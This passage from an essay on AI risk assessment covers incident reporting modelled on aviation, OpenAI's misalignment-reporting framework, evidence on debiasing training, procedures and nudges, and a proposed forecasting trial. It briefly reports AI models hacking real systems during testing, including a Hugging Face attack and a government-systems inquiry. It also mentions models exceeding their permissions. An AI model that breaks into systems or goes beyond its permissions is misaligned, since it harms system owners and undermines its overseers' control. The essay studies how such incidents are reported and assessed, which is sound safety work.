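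The review should be separate from discipline, and American aviation shows how this can work. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting system, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could punish them. NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names before sharing them. The FAA generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report mistakes to a neutral body that protects them. The evidence that reporting prevents accidents is weaker, because flying has become safer for many other reasons.

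An AI company could likewise protect employees who promptly report their own honest mistakes, and send the reports to someone outside their chain of command. That protection need not extend to the company. Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI broke the law, and a general amnesty for firms whose models break into government systems would be hard to justify.

Companies also need to share what they learn. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning TWA's. AI developers run tests similar to each other's and may have similar blind spots. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both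 said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six incident reports. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no fixed timetable for complex ones. Cases that affect outsiders fall into this last group, according to Tom's Hardware, although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. OpenAI has therefore set target dates only for the cases least likely to have harmed people outside the company.

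The law does not fully close the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki episode fits neither category neatly. A neutral body like NASA's could collect such cases from every developer and publish the organisational lessons, while withholding technical details that would help attackers. Anonymity would be harder to maintain than in aviation, because with so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which one was involved.

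The review should take place on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. In a quiet year, staff can search a random sample of old runs for breaches that the monitoring missed. If they examine 300 runs thoroughly and find none, then probably fewer than 1% of all runs contain a breach. In a company with billions of runs, that could still mean tens of millions of breaches, so staff should take extra samples from the most capable models and from tests that connect to outside systems.

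## Whether methods for reducing bias work

A company that finds its risk estimates were too low can train the people who made them, change the procedure so that assessors write down separate estimates before they talk, or change the setting so that pausing a test is the default after an alert. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2025), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, note that management researchers have paid less attention to such remedies than to the harm that bias does. They divide the remedies into debiasing and choice architecture, which work through different mental processes. Training is debiasing, while setting a default is choice architecture. A checklist can be either, depending on whether it makes people think more carefully or just makes mistakes harder to make.

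### Training people

Early training courses helped people with the kind of problem they had practised, but often not with new kinds. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with more encouraging results, funded by an American intelligence research agency. Participants played a computer game for about an hour or watched a video for about half an hour. They answered test questions before the training, right after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. One experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people). The other covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think as we do.

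| Training | Smallest reduction in bias right after | Smallest reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

The game may have worked better because it gave players practice and personal feedback. The improvement extended to types of question the training had not covered, but these were still test questions.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether a game would help people who did not know that anyone was measuring their bias. Business students in Paris signed up for a session with the game and, before or after it, solved a case in one of their ordinary classes. In the case, which was modelled on the Challenger decision, each student decided whether a racing team should race or withdraw at a known cost. A chart of engine failures at different temperatures looked inconclusive, but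 students who compared it with a chart of races without failures could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. At that rate, a company would have to train seven or eight people to change one decision, and most of the trained students still chose wrongly. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* states in its abstract that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the version of the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives 19%, which fits the raw figures (58.8 ÷ 72.2 = 0.81). The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had played six or seven weeks earlier.

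Students chose their own session dates, so those who played early may already have been more careful. This probably does not explain the result, because the gap was even larger among students who played within three days of the case (48% against 73%). A harder problem is that withdrawing was the right answer, so training that only made students more cautious could have produced the same result. Training also made students less confident, and trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing but not significantly more against it. Sellier and colleagues found that confidence did not account for the effect, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would show more directly whether students' judgement had improved. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also points out that this was a single field experiment, which others need to repeat.

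Reviews of the wider literature are less encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial in the review had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether the benefit lasted at least two weeks, and only one that tested whether it carried over to different tasks.

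Longer courses may reduce bias more than short ones. Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, compared students who had a semester of training with students in other philosophy classes. The training reduced four of the five biases it covered by more than 0.8 standard deviations, for up to 16 months. It did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

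Unlike these studies, the Good Judgment Project measured whether people became better at predicting real events, in the forecasting tournaments that first identified superforecasters. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that forecasters randomly assigned to receive training in probability were more accurate than those who were not. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Over four years of tournaments, less than an hour of training reduced forecasters' error scores by 6% to 11%.

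These scores, called Brier scores, are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave 55% to an event that happened would score 0.45², or about 0.20. Improving that score by 10% is equivalent to having said 57%. The gain per forecast is small, but the training took little time, and the result is the best evidence that training improves real probability estimates.

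The trial closest to AI risk assessment is reported in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025). Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues recruited 71 contributors to a European country's national risk assessment, of whom 56 gave usable answers. The training took about 40 minutes and combined a short lecture with the racing case. Afterwards, the analysts showed less confirmation bias on questions about topics such as floods, nuclear safety and terrorism, and improved about as much as a group of master's students.

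However, everyone received the training, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They answered the second questionnaire straight after it, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. The questions tested how analysts look for evidence, not whether their probabilities were accurate. The session took place at a conference to mark the publication of the national assessment, too late to change it.

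### Changing the procedure

A trained assessor has to remember what the course taught, but a company can build a procedure into every assessment. Some simple procedures have reduced bias in experiments. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The experts' valuations moved towards the suggestion, but only about a third as far if the experimenter first asked them for arguments against it.

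Intelligence agencies have long recommended the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst fills in a grid showing how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues compared analysts who had just learned this method with others from the same group who used no particular method, and found that those without it were slightly more accurate.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive possibilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61%. An AI company could do the same in a spreadsheet, although this wouldn't remove any bias its assessors share.

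A procedure may also work for volunteers and fail once a government requires it. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began using a safety checklist. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where hospitals had to adopt surgical checklists, found hardly any change (from 0.71% to 0.65%). Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so it is unclear whether Ontario's staff used the checklist badly or something else caused the earlier improvement. An AI company that copies a successful checklist should therefore measure whether its own staff catch more errors with it.

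### Changing the choice setting

A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and at about the same cost. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination if they were given an appointment they could cancel than if they were sent a link for booking one. OpenAI's new rule of pausing after the most severe alerts uses a default in a similar way, but it is an instruction rather than a nudge.

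In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The same year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to correct for publication bias, the tendency for successful results to be more likely to be published. If 40 teams test a useless nudge, about one will find a statistically significant benefit by luck, and if only that team publishes, the nudge will appear to work. The corrected estimate was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

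The correction depends on assumptions about which studies are missing, and results varied so much that some nudges may still work well. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by examining two American "nudge units" that kept records of all their trials. The average nudge increased the behaviour it targeted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. A new nudge will therefore probably have a small benefit. Most of these studies aimed to change behaviour, such as saving or getting vaccinated, so they provide little evidence about whether nudges would make risk estimates more accurate.

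Higher stakes do not reliably reduce bias either. In a 2023 study, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to questions that usually produce biases. The students took about 40% longer but did little or no better. Assessors who know that lives depend on their answer may likewise try harder without becoming more accurate.

### Whether the biases are real errors

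The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases are sensible rules that psychologists have tested in the wrong setting. In one of his studies with Daniel Goldstein, students were asked whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About 62% of American students correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the German students, mostly because the Germans had not heard of San Antonio. Choosing the city they recognised worked well because people hear more about large cities.

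Gigerenzer also argues that people reason better when they see counts instead of percentages. In a 1998 study he ran with Ulrich Hoffrage, doctors estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had a disease. They got 10% of the answers right when given percentages and 46% when given numbers of patients.

Erik Larson makes a broader objection in Mind Matters' *Humans Aren’t That Biased — and Machines Aren’t That Smart*. He thinks the laws of probability are the right standard for games with known rules, but not for the open world. His example is the best-known test of the conjunction fallacy. Participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

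Some people who answered the Linda problem may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. But this does not explain the results from the professional forecasters who judged scenarios about Poland, because each forecaster saw only one version and had no second option that could change how they read it. The rule they broke also holds in an open world, because two events can never happen together more often than either one happens.

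Gigerenzer's argument is stronger, but it supports using a shortcut only where experience has shown it to work. Nobody has seen enough AI catastrophes for memory to be a good guide to how common they are. His work on presenting risks as counts is more useful to assessors. For example, a company could tell its panel that "40 of 1,000 hospitals had a serious breach last year" instead of "4%". Assessors can do this only for the parts of a risk model where similar cases exist.

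Some famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate, but those that matter most to risk assessment have held up better. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 experiments with more than 6,000 people. The anchoring and framing results replicated, while two experiments on whether seeing a flag or money changes people's opinions did not. A 2020 study in 19 countries also reproduced most of the choices on which prospect theory rests. Some remedies have held up less well. A well-known study claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, but a journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. AI companies should therefore not expect this change to make risk reports much more honest.

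### Bias as an accusation

People can use research on bias to dismiss a view without examining the reasons for it. Suppose an engineer reads about the attack on Hugging Face and puts the chance of a serious AI attack on a hospital at 10%. A colleague replies that this is just the availability heuristic. The colleague may be right, but the attack is also evidence of what models can do. The colleague still has to show what probability the test results and a full list of incidents support, which could be 3% or 15%.

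Another engineer puts the chance at 0.1%, and a critic says the engineer cannot imagine a disaster that has never happened. The engineer may have imagined it in detail and concluded that the hospital's backups would prevent it. To show that the estimate is too low, the critic has to explain why the backups would fail.

If we know that someone would give the same answer whether the danger was high or low, their answer is not evidence about the danger. We should then return to the estimate we held before hearing it, not move towards the opposite view. An accusation of bias, even if true, can therefore justify giving an opinion less weight, but it is not evidence that the risk is higher or lower.

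People are also poor judges of their own bias. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found that both analysts and students thought they were less biased than average, and that these beliefs did not correlate with how much confirmation bias they showed. Someone who suspects bias should propose a test that could show the suspicion is wrong. In the first engineer's case, the company could give the same evidence, without the news story, to assessors who have not read about the attack. If they also say about 10%, the story probably did not distort the engineer's estimate.

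### A proposed code for AI safety research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles that would change how researchers produce the evidence that assessors use. Among other things, researchers would publish their plans in advance, report failures, match their claims to the evidence, have an independent team try to break any major safety result, and keep a register of what they do not know.

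The requirements increase with the stakes. An early idea needs little more than a label saying it is a conjecture, while a claim used to justify releasing a model must normally meet all eight principles. A lottery would choose some important claims for independent checking, so a laboratory could not avoid a check by presenting its strongest claims as less important. Researchers could share dangerous material only with vetted outsiders, but would have to state publicly that they had withheld it and why.

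In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded all ten papers, so this is only a rough sign of a gap. Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, and a second person scored three of them. The two agreed on 83% of the 24 scores they both gave, which suggests that other people can apply the code, though the sample is small.

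The proposal still needs work. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are 0.75 or 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. The eighth principle is also inconsistent. In the list of principles, it is to adopt habits that expose bias, such as appointing a devil's advocate, which has had little effect in experiments. In the scoring guide, it is for researchers to explain what decisions their claim can support.

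Nobody has yet tried the code as a whole. Navaie says it is not "a validated intervention" and suggests that a journal, funder or laboratory adopt it for one group of projects and compare them with another group. Some evidence from medicine supports publishing plans in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. They found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, but only 2 of 25 did afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials in advance. Other things changed over the same period, but registration probably made it harder to report only favourable outcomes.

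### A trial on AI risk judgements

Researchers have tried few remedies on judgements about AI risk. The adversarial collaboration hardly changed people's estimates, and the Delphi study had no comparison group that answered without seeing other people's views. Randomised experiments on question wording showed that the wording changed people's answers, but did not show which answers were better. No published trial appears to have tested training, premortems, checklists or nudges on people who assess AI risks. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend several remedies that have worked for judgements on other topics, such as showing probabilities as graphs so that people give more weight to how common an event is.

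One feasible trial would use events whose outcomes would be known within a few months. An independent body could recruit about 100 assessors from several developers, evaluation organisations and security firms, and give them the test results for several models about to be released. The assessors would estimate the probability of each of 40 events, such as outside testers getting past a model's safeguards within a week, or a model exceeding its permissions more than ten times in its first month. Using several models would prevent one surprising release from determining the result.

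All the assessors would answer the first 20 questions in their usual way. The organisers would then randomly assign half of them to follow a short procedure for the other 20 questions. This group would write down how often similar events had happened, make an estimate alone, list two reasons why it might be wrong, and then give a final answer. The other assessors would continue as before.

The main outcome would be the Brier score on the last 20 questions, which the organisers should specify in advance. Suppose the average score is 0.20, the standard deviation between people is 0.05, and the procedure reduces the average by 10%, about as much as the Good Judgment Project's training did. The organisers would then need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If scores on the first 20 questions correlate at 0.7 with scores on the last 20, adjusting for the earlier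 scores reduces the number needed to about 50 per group.

The organisers should also compare each group's average estimate with how often the events happened. If the procedure only made people more alarmed, their scores could improve in a period with many incidents and worsen in a quiet one. The questions should therefore include some on which the usual estimates are likely to be too high, such as whether criminals will use a newly reported flaw within a month. A second round of questions three months later would show whether assessors still followed the procedure without a reminder.
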